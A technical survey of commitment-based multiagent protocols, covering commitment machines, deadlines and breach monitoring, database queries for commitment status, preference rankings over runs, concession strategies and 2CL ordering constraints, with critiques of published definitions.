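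The new state can make other actions possible. Suppose the shopkeeper may stamp a guarantee only after both the goods and the payment have changed hands. No state in the original machine meets this condition, so none of its runs contains a stamp. After the repair, the shopkeeper could swap and then stamp. The algorithm therefore reports failure if a new state allows an action that was impossible in every original state that the new state entails.

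A failure does not always mean that the protocol is bad. If the designer forgot the state in which both things have happened, they can add it and compile again. If they left it out for a reason, such as a security rule, the failure prevents the repair from undoing their decision without their noticing.

Singh's last theorem is that whenever the algorithm succeeds, its result is coherent. This is false for the published algorithm, which checks only the strongest states in S. Suppose the shop counter has no stamp but S also contains *goods* ∧ *pay* ∧ *receipt*. This is now the only strongest state, and the swap causes no conflict there, so the algorithm reports success without adding anything. But from "true", the swap still leads to *goods* and *pay* with no strongest result. An algorithm that checked every state would find the conflict.

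### Choosing the states

The completeness theorem compares the compiled automaton only with the states the designer has listed. If a NetBill customer pays first, the only listed state that follows from the payment is "true". Singh's compiler therefore adds a loop on the start state, and the automaton behaves as if the customer had not paid.

Coherence does not rule this out, because "true" is the strongest state available. The ban in the 2001 compiler would have blocked the payment.

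A designer can prevent such losses by including in each state what has *not* happened. If the start state contains ¬*pay*, a payment cannot lead back to it, and the compiler omits the payment unless S has a state that records it. This makes the formulas longer, and the final receipt must explicitly clear the record before the next sale begins.

Negations also help specify which states are good. In Singh's version of NetBill, *request* is good, and so is every later state that contains it. The automaton would therefore accept a run in which the customer repeats an acceptance forever and the merchant never delivers. If the formula for *request* also included the condition that no commitments exist, those later states would not entail it.

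One of Singh's criteria for choosing states is that from every state in which a commitment holds, the agents should be able to reach one in which the debtor has discharged it. Software can check this on the compiled automaton, but the check would not reveal the lost payment, because the merchant had not yet promised anything.

Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, in *A Generalized Commitment Machine for 2CL Protocols and its Implementation*, point out that the same protocol gives different machines depending on the choice of S and G. A machine that includes every reachable state can infer all the possible interactions, while one with fewer states can infer only some of them. Their tool generates every reachable state, so none is missing through oversight, but this makes the graph larger. The graph for NetBill has more than a hundred states, partly because the tool also records each operation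 on a commitment as a fact.

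## Deadlines and broken commitments

Suppose a NetBill customer has had the goods for a month and has not paid. None of the machines described so far can classify this as a breach, because the commitment C(c, m, pay) has no time limit and the customer can always pay later. *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus* accepts that a monitor can detect the fulfilment of such a commitment but not its violation. An observer can treat the commitment as violated if it is still open when the run ends, but some relationships have no agreed end.

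When a person says "I will send you the goods", they imply a range of times, and the listener usually knows roughly what it is. Software needs the range stated explicitly, so Mallya, Yolum and Singh, in *Resolving Commitments Among Autonomous Agents*, attach a time interval to the condition of a commitment.

### At some point, or throughout

A condition can relate to an interval in two ways. In words rather than their symbols:

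- some[d₁, d₂] p: p holds at one or more instants from d₁ to d₂.
- every[d₁, d₂] p: p holds at every instant from d₁ to d₂.

A customer who must pay by 31 March has a commitment of the "some" kind, while a firm that must keep a network running during business hours has one of the "every" kind. The two kinds differ in how early anyone can tell whether the commitment has been kept or broken.

| Condition | Can be known true | Can be known false |
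|---|---|---|
| some[d₁, d₂] p | From d₁, as soon as p holds | Only at d₂ |
| every[d₁, d₂] p | Only at d₂ | From d₁, as soon as p fails |

Mallya and colleagues define satisfaction and breach in a model where the past is fixed and the future branches. The debtor satisfies a commitment by discharging it while it is active, and breaches it once no possible future contains the discharge. Both states are permanent, and a new commitment is in neither.

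This definition allows a breach before the deadline. If a merchant promises to deliver a manuscript by Friday but burns the only copy before then, no future contains the delivery, and the breach occurs on the day of the fire. The table would put the breach on Friday because it is based only on the dates, not on what p means.

### An offer and a warranty

On 1 March 2027, a merchant offers a program for $12. The offer is open until the end of 10 March, and the merchant will deliver within five days of payment. Representing this commitment requires a time limit on the antecedent (payment) as well as on the consequent (delivery). *Representing and monitoring social commitments* allows both in its event calculus version.

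If the customer has not paid by the end of 10 March, the offer expires and nobody is in breach. If the customer pays on 8 March, the commitment detaches and the goods are due by 13 March. Delivery on 12 March satisfies the commitment. If the merchant has delivered nothing by the end of 13 March, it is in breach.

Now suppose the merchant delivers on 12 March and guarantees the program will work for a year. The condition is every[12 March 2027, 11 March 2028] works. If the program fails on 2 June, the merchant is in breach that day. If it never fails, the merchant fulfils the commitment only at the end of 11 March 2028. Even a one-minute failure violates the condition, however quickly the merchant repairs the program.

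Mallya and colleagues represent a typical warranty as a promise that either the product will work throughout the period or the seller will replace it. In their "warranty paradox", a company rents out a car on Friday, guarantees it until Monday and promises a replacement if it breaks down, but closes for the weekend. If the car breaks down on Saturday, the first alternative has failed and the time for the second has already run out. A warranty is worth having only if the seller can still replace the product whenever it might fail.

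Torroni, Chesani and colleagues (2009), in *Social Commitments in Time*, object to the either-or form because it would let the company satisfy its commitment by exchanging a working car for a broken one. They instead make the replacement a separate commitment that arises only if the car breaks down. This is closer to what the customer was promised, and it also records the breakdown as a failure.

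### Commitments that nobody can enforce

In July, a hotel gives a customer a coupon that expires the same day but is valid only during next year's spring break. Mallya and colleagues express this with one interval inside another:

some[today] (every[spring break] discount).

The outer interval requires an answer by tonight, but whether the inner condition holds can't be known until the end of spring break. Such a condition is called unresolvable. It is as bad for the creditor as a breach, but the customer's agent can detect it in advance and reject the coupon in July.

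Two intervals can be arranged in 13 ways, depending on the order of their start and end points. If the outer condition is "some" and the inner one is "every", the five arrangements in which the inner interval ends after the outer one are unresolvable. If the outer condition is "every", the inner one must have an answer at every instant of the outer interval.

Their model also requires that an agent be able to discharge a new commitment. Read strictly, this means that the hotel has not made a commitment, which would favor the hotel. It seems better to let the commitment exist and flag it as unenforceable.

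Torroni and colleagues find the same fault without nesting. They treat the start and end of the discount as unknown times that must lie within both today and spring break. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values meeting a set of conditions, finds that no such times exist. Variables also help express offers that Mallya and colleagues' notation cannot, such as a free week's rental in every month of 2009.

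### Detecting a breach during a run

The reactive event calculus of Chesani and colleagues is a version of the event calculus for monitoring. It stores the intervals during which each fluent has held and updates them whenever an event arrives. In the version presented in *Representing and monitoring social commitments*, the state of a commitment is a fluent. An unconditional commitment can be active, satisfied, violated or cancelled. A conditional commitment is active until it detaches or expires.

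Cancelling a commitment is an action by the debtor, whereas a violation results from inaction. The debtor can cancel only before the deadline, so it cannot avoid a recorded violation by cancelling afterwards.

If any event occurs after the deadline d₂ while the commitment is still active, the commitment becomes violated. The monitor has no clock, so if no event occurs after the deadline, it reports nothing. Sending it regular "tick" events, or an alarm just after each deadline, solves this problem.

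A car rental illustrates the rules. John rents a car from day 10 to day 20 for $500, which a colleague pays on time. The car breaks down on day 13. The agency now owes John $200 by the next day and a replacement by day 15, with a penalty of $20 for each day of delay. It pays the $200 on time but replaces the car only on day 18, so it owes a further $60, which it pays on day 30. The monitor reports two violations, one for the breakdown and one for the late replacement, although the agency has paid everything it owed for them.

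Under the rules as printed, the $60 debt in this example would not arise without an alarm on day 16 or 17. The penalty rule applies only if the commitment to replace the car is already violated when the new car arrives. No other event falls between days 15 and 18, so without the alarm, the car's arrival would be the first event to reveal the violation.

The rules also reintroduce a fault from the original event calculus machine. A conditional commitment detaches only if an event makes its antecedent true while the commitment is active, so a customer who promises to pay for goods that have already arrived owes nothing, as in state 13 of that machine.

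A monitor's verdicts should not change after someone has acted on them, but they can if a commitment leaves something unspecified. Suppose a husband promises his wife he will get some food for dinner. He buys pizza at time 20, and the monitor reports that he has kept his promise. He then buys chicken at time 30, and the monitor adds a second answer, in which the promise was about chicken and he kept it only at time 30. The designer can require irrevocable answers, but this restricts how the rules may use variables.

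In tests on a laptop, the monitor processed 6,000 events from 200 rentals in 277 seconds, and the slowest event took 294 milliseconds. Multiplying the number of contract clauses by 50 made no significant difference. Increasing the agency's fleet from 200 cars to 20,000 raised the total to 3,467 seconds and the slowest event to about 2.5 seconds. These speeds are adequate for car rental, but each event takes longer than the last because the monitor keeps everything. A permanent service would therefore need a rule for discarding old events.

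### Making up for a late performance

Paying after the deadline does not satisfy the original commitment. In Torroni and colleagues' account, the debtor takes on a further commitment to compensate, and the amount can depend on how late the payment is.

Torroni and colleagues give the example of an Italian property tax due between 1 and 16 June. An owner who misses the deadline can correct this voluntarily by paying the tax, a 3% sanction and interest, unless the authorities have already sent notice of an investigation. On a tax of €100, with interest at 2.5% a year, an owner who pays a year late owes €105.50. They suggest that a monitor could distinguish this owner, who is in partial violation, from one who never pays.

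Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2010), in *Monitoring Time-Aware Social Commitments with Reactive Event Calculus*, add a state called "compensated", which a broken commitment enters as soon as the compensating commitment begins. In their example, an agency guarantees a car for three days and promises a replacement within one day if it breaks down. The car breaks down, and the replacement takes four days. The monitor marks the guarantee as compensated even though the replacement was late, and marks the promise of a replacement as violated. They also mention waiting until the debtor has kept the compensating commitment, which would give "compensated" its ordinary meaning. The later version drops the state and leaves the original commitment violated.

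### Cupid: asking the database

*Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) presents a language for defining commitments over the records of orders, payments and shipments that businesses already keep in databases. A designer specifies the events that create, detach and discharge a commitment, with their time limits. The language translates each question about the commitment's status into a query in relational algebra, the set of operations on tables that underlies ordinary database software.

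One of their examples fits the $12 program. A quote creates the commitment. An order and payment of at least 90% of the price within ten days of the quote detach the commitment, and shipment within five days of the payment discharges it.

| Query | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Created | Quotes |
| Detached | Quotes with an order and a payment on time |
| Discharged | Shipments on time that match a quote or a payment |
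| Expired | Quotes without an order and a payment on time |
| Violated | Quotes with an order and a payment on time, but no shipment on time |

A commitment can appear in more than one result. If the merchant ships early and the customer pays only after the ten days, the quote is both discharged and expired. If the customer never pays, the quote is only expired, because the time limit on the shipment starts at the payment. A violation stays in the results even after a late shipment.

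It is difficult to date something that did not happen. Cupid dates a missed shipment to its deadline. If the customer pays on 8 March and nothing arrives by the deadline of 13 March, the violation is dated 13 March, no matter when anyone runs the query. This requires no alarm, but an agent has to run the query to find out about the violation.

Cupid counts an event as on time only if it occurs *before* the end of the interval, whereas Mallya and colleagues include the last instant. If time is measured in whole days and the interval ends on 13 March, a shipment that day is late in Cupid but on time under Mallya and colleagues' definition. Agents that share a contract therefore have to agree on this convention too.

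A compensation rule can refer to the violation directly. Chopra and Singh specify a refund of 110% of the payment within nine days of the violation, which here means $13.20 before 22 March. As written, the rule still applies if the merchant ships late, on 14 March, so the customer could keep both the program and the refund. A designer who does not want this has to add an exception for late shipments.

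The queries depend on records that refer to each other. Mallya and colleagues give every commitment a unique identifier, so that one payment of $5 cannot settle two promises of $5. Cupid instead relies on database keys, such as an order number on each payment. If payments carried no order number, they could not be matched to orders, and the query for detached commitments would always return nothing.

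Chopra and Singh prove that every query on a finite database returns a finite result. They leave measurements of speed to later work.

### Deadlines that depend on other events

A time limit does not help if the event that starts it never happens. Suppose a customer must pay within five days of an inspection, but the inspection never takes place. The commitment then has no deadline, so the customer can put off paying indefinitely without breaking it, just as if no time limit had been set.

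Chopra and Singh prove that a commitment always reaches an outcome in finite time if its time limits meet two conditions. Every limit on the antecedent must be finite and count from the commitment's creation. Every limit on the consequent must be finite and count from the commitment's creation or detachment.

One of their own examples breaks the rule. The merchant's quote detaches when the customer commits to paying, as in NetBill, but the merchant must ship within five days of the *payment*. If the customer never pays, the customer's commitment is violated after ten days, while the merchant's stays open. The result is not unfair, since the merchant has done nothing wrong, but the merchant's agent remains obligated indefinitely unless the designer adds a rule that the customer's breach releases it.

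Delegation can also create mismatched deadlines. A merchant that must deliver by 13 March might hire a courier who has until 15 March. Both could then believe that everything is on schedule while the customer's deadline passes. *A Retrospective on the Reactive Event Calculus and Commitment Modeling Language* (Torroni, Chesani and colleagues, 2011) describes follow-up work in which agents diagnose and correct such mismatches. It also describes work on identifying conflicting commitments, which can reveal a violation before it happens.

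### Paying for an offer that has lapsed

If the customer pays on 12 March, two days after the offer closed, both systems treat the offer as expired. The payment does not detach any commitment, so under the rules the merchant has the money and owes neither the program nor a refund, an outcome few customers would accept.

The designer has to decide what a late payment means. It could count as a new offer from the customer, which the merchant may accept or decline. Or the merchant could commit in advance to returning any payment that arrives after the deadline. Cupid can express the second option as another commitment, detached by a payment on or after 11 March and discharged by a refund.

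### When the creditor is to blame

Both systems determine violations from dates and events, regardless of why the debtor failed. Suppose the customer pays $12 on 8 March and then refuses every delivery until the deadline passes. The merchant's commitment counts as violated, and under the compensation rule the merchant owes $13.20, so the customer gains $1.20 by refusing the goods.

The car rental rules are even easier to exploit. They treat the car as broken once the customer *reports* a breakdown, so a customer who wrecks the car, or only says it has broken down, is owed $200.

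A designer can provide for foreseen cases by letting a refused delivery release the merchant, or by making the consequent "the merchant has offered the goods", which is within the merchant's power. They can also treat a breakdown report as a dialectical commitment, so that the customer is accountable if it is false. But these rules work only if the refusal or the false report leaves evidence. If the customer's agent silently discards the merchant's messages, the merchant's database records a delivery and the customer's does not, and nobody can tell from the dates in either one who was at fault.

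## Choosing among permitted runs: preferences, exceptions and risk

A sale can go badly without anyone missing a deadline or breaking a commitment. Suppose a customer pays for some goods, sends them back and gets a refund. The protocol permits every step, and neither party owes anything at the end, but both would have preferred an ordinary sale.

A commitment protocol defines which runs are permitted. Mallya and Singh point out in *Specifying and Resolving Preferences Among Agent Interaction Patterns* that it does not distinguish normal runs from those permitted only for exceptions. Designers permit returns and refunds so that agents can handle problems, but agents may then choose these runs even when there is no problem.

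They solve this by ranking the permitted runs separately from the protocol, so two markets can share a protocol but rank its runs differently. Winikoff and colleagues instead label final states as good or bad, which is less precise because two runs can end in the same state without being equally desirable.

### Describing sets of runs

A flexible protocol has too many runs to rank one by one, so Mallya and Singh rank sets of runs. They describe each set in a small language that Singh designed for coordinating web services (*Distributed Enactment of Multiagent Workflows*, 2003). In one of Singh's examples, a firm that assembles hoses and valves cancels its order for elbow joints if the valve supplier fails.

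The language describes runs by their events, which in a purchase are *pay*, *ship*, *return* and *refund*. Each event has a complement, such as *no refund*, which means that the event never happens in the run. An event happens at most once. Three operators combine events into constraints:

- A ∧ B: both A and B hold.
- A ∨ B: at least one of them holds.
- A · B: one can cut the run in two so that A holds in the first part and B in the rest.

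The purchase protocol has three constraints:

1. *no refund* ∨ (*pay* · *refund*): a refund can only follow a payment.
2. *no return* ∨ (*ship* · *return*): a return can only follow a shipment.
3. *no pay* ∨ *no return* ∨ *refund*: a customer who has paid and returned the goods gets a refund.

The protocol should permit the runs that satisfy all three constraints. Mallya and Singh's definition, as printed, permits any run that satisfies at least one. A customer who never paid could then get a refund, because that run satisfies the second constraint. Their examples make sense only if all three constraints must hold.

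### A purchase with ranked runs

Mallya and Singh rank five sets of runs on three levels.

| Level | Set of runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Payment and shipment, with no return and no refund | ship, pay |
| Middle | A return and then a refund | ship, pay, return, refund |
| Middle | A refund and then a return | pay, ship, refund, return |
| Worst | A return without a refund | None, if the customer has paid |
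| Worst | A shipment and a refund without a return | pay, ship, refund |

If one set of runs ranks above another, every run in the first is preferable to every run in the second. The relation is transitive, and no set ranks above itself. It can be partial, so the designer doesn't have to decide whether a return should come before a refund.

Two ranked sets must not share a run, since that run would be preferable to itself. Mallya and Singh therefore count a run that fits both sets only in the higher one. They also remove any run the protocol forbids, and conclude that the set of returns without a refund is empty. This conclusion is right only for goods the customer has paid for. The protocol also permits a customer to return unpaid goods, and it would be odd to rank that run among the worst.

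Some permitted runs have no rank. If the customer pays and the merchant never ships, the run satisfies all three constraints but belongs to none of the five sets, although few outcomes are worse for the customer. A ranking therefore can't replace the commitments, which record whether the merchant still owes the goods.

### From a ranking to the next message

A constraint describes a whole run, but an agent has to choose in the middle of one. Singh's language handles this by *residuation*, which calculates what remains of a constraint D after an event e. The result is written D/e. If D is *pay* · *return* · *refund*, then:

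- D/*pay* is *return* · *refund*, because the payment has been made.
- D/*ship* is still D, because D does not mention shipping.
- D/*refund* is 0, which no run satisfies, because the refund has come too early.

An agent can residuate every ranked constraint by each possible next event, and repeat this for the events after that. The result is a tree in which each point has several possible futures. This tree gives the preferences their branching-time meaning, even though each constraint is true or false of a single run.

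The agent then prefers one event to another if the first leaves open a set of runs that ranks above every set the second leaves open. At the start of the purchase, a return or a refund would rule out the best set. Payment and shipment both leave it open, so they tie.

This rule considers only the best case. Suppose one action leaves open the best set and the worst, while another leaves open only a middle set. Under the earlier rule in Mallya's *Modeling and Enacting Business Processes via Commitment Protocols Among Agents*, each action beats the other, so the agent has no best choice. Under the later rule, the riskier action ranks higher. This suits an agent that controls what happens next, but in a sale another party often makes the next move.

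Mallya and Singh claim that their *denotational* and *operational* accounts of constraints agree. In the denotational account, a constraint means the set of runs that satisfy it. In the operational account, an agent updates the constraint's formula after each event. If the accounts agree, updating the formula always gives the same answer as examining the whole set of runs, which may be infinite.

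For single constraints, this relies on Singh's theorem that the equations for residuation are sound and complete. Mallya and Singh state no such theorem for rankings, and their algorithm doesn't quite match their definition. The algorithm starts from the ranked constraints alone, so an agent may aim for a run that the protocol forbids. To match the definition, the agent would first have to remove from each set the forbidden runs and any runs already in a higher set.

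### Combining the ranking with each agent's policy

The ranking is the designer's view of what is normal, and each agent also has a private policy. Mallya and Singh combine the two in OWL-P, a language in which protocols consist of rules, such as one by which a merchant that receives a request sends a quote if its policy allows. The policy determines which actions the agent is willing to take, and the ranking is then used to select among them. If several of the agent's own actions tie, the agent uses its policy to choose between them.

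An agent can also wait. Suppose the ranking places requesting a quote above paying immediately, but the customer's policy currently allows neither. If no deadline requires the customer to act, it can wait to see whether the merchant sends a quote or the goods.

In this method, the customer and the merchant each apply their own policy when they act, and they share only the designer's ranking. The method never merges their preferences into a joint ranking.

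### Expected and unexpected exceptions

Mallya and Singh (2005), in *Modeling Exceptions via Commitment Protocols*, use rankings to define exceptions, abnormal conditions that arise during a run. They do not consider network or database failures. An exception need not be bad for everyone. For example, a customer may see paying through a bank as an opportunity, while a hotel that expects the money from the customer treats it as an exception.

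Their main example is a hotel booking. The customer asks about a room, the hotel reports a vacancy, the customer books, the hotel confirms, and the customer pays. But the hotel may instead respond to the booking by saying that the room is no longer available. A designer who expects this can rank such runs below the others and declare them exceptions.

A run can be an exception without breaching a commitment. In this version, the hotel has promised to confirm only if the customer pays, so it may still withdraw after the booking. Mallya's thesis also gives a version in which the hotel promises to confirm if the customer *books*. There, the hotel owes the confirmation as soon as the booking arrives, so withdrawing would break a commitment, however the designer ranks the run.

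The thesis ranks the booking runs by severity:

| Level | Runs |
|---|---|
| Normal | The hotel confirms and the customer then pays, or the customer pays and the hotel then confirms |
| Exception | The hotel confirms and then cancels, or the customer pays and then gets a refund |
| Severe exception | The customer pays and the hotel then cancels, or the hotel confirms and the customer then cancels the payment |

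Suppose the customer pays, the hotel confirms and then cancels, and there is no refund. Mallya lists this run as severe. But it contains a payment followed by a confirmation, so it also satisfies a constraint for normal runs. Since a run counts only in the highest set it belongs to, the definition classifies it as normal. The designer can fix this by adding *no cancellation* to the normal sets, as the best set in the purchase example includes *no return* and *no refund*.

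A designer can't rank an event that nobody foresaw, such as a fire that destroys the room after the hotel has confirmed it. For these cases, Mallya and Singh propose adding new runs while the protocol is in progress. They keep a library of exception handlers, each of which is a small set of runs. In one handler, a debtor delegates its commitment to a third agent, who discharges it. The hotel can use this handler to pass the booking to another hotel after the fire, and a customer who runs out of money can use it to have a bank pay.

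An operation called *merge* splices the handler into the protocol, producing longer runs that each contain a run of the protocol and a run of the handler, with the states of each in their original order. The designer specifies which states count as similar. For example, the rule can be that two states are similar if every agent has the same claims in both, whoever the debtors are. Under this rule, a run in which the bank pays still counts as a run of the booking protocol.

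Ranking exceptions in advance requires the designer to know the business well, but agents can then handle them quickly during the run. Splicing requires less foresight, but can be slow because an agent has to search the library. The handler also depends on other agents, since the second hotel may be full and the bank may refuse. Mallya and Singh accept that a delegation may need the agreement of all three parties. In an open system, the splice itself should also need agreement, because neither side can change a public protocol alone.

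### The risk of going first

In the ranked purchase, payment and shipment tie as the first event, so the ranking does not determine which party should go first and risk the other not following. If each waits for the other, neither acts. *Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession* (Yolum and Singh, 2007) starts from this problem.

Wan and Singh proved that such circles deadlock, and they also describe how agents can detect one without a coordinator. Each agent sends a list of names to the agents it depends on, and they pass it along. An agent that receives a list containing its own name is in a circle and can decide whether to give way.

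Yolum and Singh adapt *monotonic concession*, a negotiation method in which both sides improve their offers step by step. In their version, the agents take turns strengthening their commitments, and an agent can stop if the other does not do the same.

The safest opening for the customer is C(c, m, goods, pay), because the customer then owes nothing until the goods arrive. If the customer offered to pay in return for a promise of the goods, they could owe money for goods that never come. An unconditional promise to pay would be worse, because the customer would owe money without getting even a promise in return.

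### Costs and valuations

Each agent gives a positive value to its goals and a negative value to its tasks. For example, a customer might value some goods at $11, while handing them over costs the merchant $9. At a price of $10, each gains $1 from the sale.

Commitments have values too. Write v<sub>x</sub>(p) for the value of p to agent x. Yolum and Singh call a valuation *coherent* if it meets these conditions:

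- An empty state is worth 0, and the value of any other state is the sum of the values of what holds in it.
- If p is a goal of x, then 0 ≤ v<sub>x</sub>(C(y, x, p)) ≤ v<sub>x</sub>(p). A promise is worth at most as much as its fulfilment.
- If q is a task for x, then v<sub>x</sub>(q) ≤ v<sub>x</sub>(C(x, y, q)) ≤ 0. Owing something costs at most as much as doing it.
- A conditional promise is worth no more to the creditor than an unconditional one, but no less than an unconditional one combined with the cost of meeting the condition. The reverse holds for the debtor.

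The difference between the value of a promise and the value of its fulfilment reflects how much the creditor trusts the debtor.

Six rules describe the concessions that an agent x, which wants p, can make to an agent y, which wants q. The rules allow these concessions but do not require them.

| Rule | Situation | Move by x |
|---|---|---|
| Create | x wants p | Offer C(x, y, p, q) |
| Challenge | y has offered C(y, x, q, p) | Make the counter-offer C(x, y, p, q) |
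| Accept | y has offered C(y, x, q, p) | Promise C(x, y, q) |
| Complement | Both conditional offers are in force | Replace its own offer with C(x, y, q) |
| Ponens | y has promised C(y, x, p), and x has offered C(x, y, p, q) | Replace its own offer with C(x, y, q) |
| Discharge | Each has made an unconditional promise | Bring about q |

An agent that doesn't trust its partner enough to accept can challenge the offer instead. For instance, a merchant can answer "I will pay if you deliver" with "I will deliver if you pay".

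### A sale in small concessions

In Yolum and Singh's numerical example, each agent values what it wants at 2, an unconditional promise of it at 1 and a conditional promise at 0.5. Handing over what it offers in return is worth −1, promising it unconditionally −0.5 and promising it conditionally −0.25. The last column gives the sum of the two agents' values, which Yolum and Singh call social welfare.

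| Move | Rule | Customer | Merchant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer offers to pay if the goods arrive | Create | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The merchant promises the goods | Accept | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The customer promises to pay | Ponens | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The merchant delivers | Discharge | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| The customer pays | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Each move lowers the value for the agent that makes it and raises the other agent's value by more. The customer's value never falls below −0.25 and the merchant's never falls below 0, whereas a merchant who delivered the goods unasked would start at −1.

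Small steps reduce the risk less than it appears from these numbers. After delivering, the merchant stands at 0 only because it values the customer's promise at 1. If the customer never pays, the merchant loses the goods and ends at −1, the same as if it had delivered first, though it now has a claim against the customer.

Yolum and Singh state that each move under their rules lowers the value of the agent that makes it, raises the other agent's value, and raises the total. Their main theorem is that if every agent applies one of the rules at every move, the protocol reaches a final state, in which both agents have what they wanted.

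However, the total does not always rise. Suppose an honest merchant values a promise to deliver at −1, the same as delivering, while a suspicious customer values this promise at only 0.1. These valuations are coherent, but when the merchant accepts the customer's offer, the total falls by 0.9. The property therefore fails when trust is low, which is when agents most need small concessions.

The last row of the table also has no rule. The discharge rule requires the other agent's promise to still be open, but the merchant's promise ended when it delivered. This looks like an oversight, and a rule for paying after delivery would fix it. But paying lowers the customer's value from 1.5 to 1, and the customer has nothing more to gain from the merchant, so the reason to pay has to come from outside the sale.

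Finally, the theorem assumes that every agent keeps conceding, which a cautious agent refuses to do. It is best read as a claim that concessions can lead to a completed sale if both sides are willing to make them.

### Whose preferences to record

A designer needs to know the market to rank runs well. In the ranked purchase, a refund without a return is among the worst outcomes. But if a merchant sells a program through NetBill, a customer who returns it can keep a copy, so the merchant may not care about the return. Similarly, whether a hotel's unrequested vacancy report counts as advertising or spam depends on the market.

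Mallya and Singh therefore want published protocols to come with several rankings, and the parties to negotiate which one to use before they start. A customer who dislikes cancellations could then choose a hotel that agrees to treat them as exceptions. Mallya and Singh leave the method of negotiation to future work.

A public ranking is a useful shared default because both parties can refer to it when they argue about who should go first. Valuations, however, are better kept private. A merchant that learns the customer values the goods at $11 has a reason to raise the price from $10 to just under $11. Yolum and Singh keep valuations private, so no agent can calculate the total in their table.

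In *Dynamically generated commitment protocols in open systems*, Günay, Winikoff and Yolum (2014) also start from the individual agent. The agent generates protocols that would let it reach its goals, ranks them by its own expected utility, and negotiates with the other agents about which one to use. It can keep the ranking private, though its proposals may still reveal something about what it wants.

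When an agent's policy conflicts with the public ranking, the policy takes precedence. Mallya and Singh say that policies should generally follow the ranking, but they call checking this "nontrivial" and give no method. An observer can see that an agent chose a low-ranked run, but not whether a higher-ranked one was acceptable to it. An agent that chooses the lowest-ranked permitted run still complies with the protocol if it keeps its commitments. To rule that run out, the designer has to change the commitments or add a binding constraint on the order of events.

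## Rules about the order in which commitments arise

If a customer asks a NetBill merchant for a quote and the merchant never replies, the run still ends in an acceptable state in the commitment machine, because the request creates no commitment that could be left unfulfilled. The customer has no grounds for complaint, even though they asked in order to get an answer.

Commitments specify what each message means but not how the agents will use the messages, and a run is judged only by whether the agents have discharged their commitments. *Commitment-based Protocols with Behavioral Rules and Correctness Properties of MAS*, by Baldoni, Baroglio and Marengo, therefore adds rules about the order in which facts and commitments arise. Unlike Mallya and Singh's rankings, these rules are binding, so an agent that ignores one violates the protocol.

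### What a handshake means and when to use it

The philosopher John Searle distinguished *constitutive* rules, which create a form of activity by specifying what an action counts as, from *regulative* rules, which govern behaviour that could exist without them.

Baldoni, Baroglio and Marengo, in *Behavior-Oriented Commitment-based Protocols*, illustrate the difference between constitutive and regulative rules with a handshake. The rule that shaking hands counts as reaching an agreement is constitutive, and the rule that the parties negotiate first is regulative. Someone who offers a hand before the negotiation starts performs a familiar action, but the other party won't know how to interpret it. A rule that a merchant ships only after payment is also regulative, because the merchant can physically ship anything it has in stock before the customer pays.

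A protocol in their model has four parts, written ⟨R, F, A, C⟩:

- R is the set of roles.
- F is the set of literals, meaning the facts and commitments that the social state can contain, and their negations.
- A is the set of actions, each with its effect on the social state. This is the constitutive part.
- C is the set of constraints. This is the regulative part, and if it is empty, an ordinary commitment protocol remains.

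The constraints relate literals to one another and do not refer to actions. Baldoni and colleagues write them in 2CL, the "Constraints among Commitments Language".

### Seven relations

The meaning of each 2CL relation is a formula of linear temporal logic, which describes a single run as an endless sequence of states. It needs four operators:

- ◇a: a holds now or at some later time.
- □a: a holds now and at all later times.
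- ○a: a holds in the next state.
- a U b: a holds until b does. This is the weak form of "until", so if b never holds, a must hold forever.

In the table, a could stand for "the customer has an open request" and b for "the merchant has an open offer". Commas separate the states of a run, and a dash marks a state in which neither condition holds. Neither condition holds in any state after the last one shown.

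| Relation | Formula | Satisfied by | Violated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| a correlates with b | ◇a → ◇b | b, a | a, – |
| a co-exists with b | (◇a → ◇b) ∧ (◇b → ◇a) | b, a | b, – |
| a has response b | □(a → ◇b) | a, –, b | b, a |
| a before b | ¬b U a | a, – | b, a |
| a causes b | □(a → ◇b) ∧ (¬b U a) | a, –, b | a, – |
| a is a premise of b | □(○b → a) | a, – | a, –, b |
| a has immediate response b | □(a → ○b) | a, b | a, – |

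"Cause" simply combines "response" and "before". It has nothing to do with the causal logic of the nonmonotonic machine.

"Correlation" and "response" differ only if b can stop holding. If b stays true forever, as "the merchant has sent a quote" does, an early b still holds when a arrives, so the two relations accept the same runs. They differ for commitments because a commitment can end before a arrives.

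Each relation also has a negative form. "Not response" is □(a → ¬◇b), so whenever a holds, b must not hold then or later. The logical negation of "response" is different because it would require a to happen at some point. Marengo (2013), in *2CL Protocols*, drops "immediate response" and changes the formula for "not before" to □(◇b → ¬a), which unintentionally makes it logically equivalent to "not response". "Not cause" combines the two, so all three now express the same rule.

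### Six constraints for NetBill

The version of NetBill in the 2010 paper has nine messages, because it separates the order from the acceptance and the key from the receipt, and lets the customer reject a quote.

| Message | Sender | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price request | Customer | Creates C(c, m, purchase) |
| Quote | Merchant | Creates C(m, c, sold) and C(m, c, encrypted) |
| Acceptance | Customer | Creates C(c, m, paid) |
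| Rejection | Customer | rejected; deletes C(c, m, purchase) |
| Order | Customer | purchase |
| Delivery | Merchant | sold, encrypted; creates C(m, c, key) and C(m, c, receipt) |
| Payment | Customer | paid |
| Key | Merchant | key |
| Receipt | Merchant | receipt |

Here *encrypted* means that the merchant has sent the encrypted goods. The constraints are:

| | First condition | Relation | Second condition |
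|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | C(c, m, purchase) | cause | C(m, c, sold) ∧ C(m, c, encrypted) |
| c2 | C(m, c, sold) ∧ C(m, c, encrypted) | before | either rejected, or C(c, m, paid) ∧ purchase |
| c3 | C(c, m, paid) ∧ purchase | cause | C(m, c, key) ∧ C(m, c, receipt) ∧ sold ∧ encrypted |
| c4 | C(m, c, key) ∧ C(m, c, receipt) ∧ sold ∧ encrypted | cause | paid |
| c5 | paid | cause | key |
| c6 | key | cause | receipt |

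Under c1, a request must lead to a quote, and no quote may come before the request. Under c2, the customer may reject the quote, or accept it and order, only after the merchant has sent it. c2 restricts only the sequence, so the customer need not answer. Once the customer has accepted and ordered, c3 obliges the merchant to deliver. After delivery the customer must pay, after payment the merchant must send the key, and the receipt follows.

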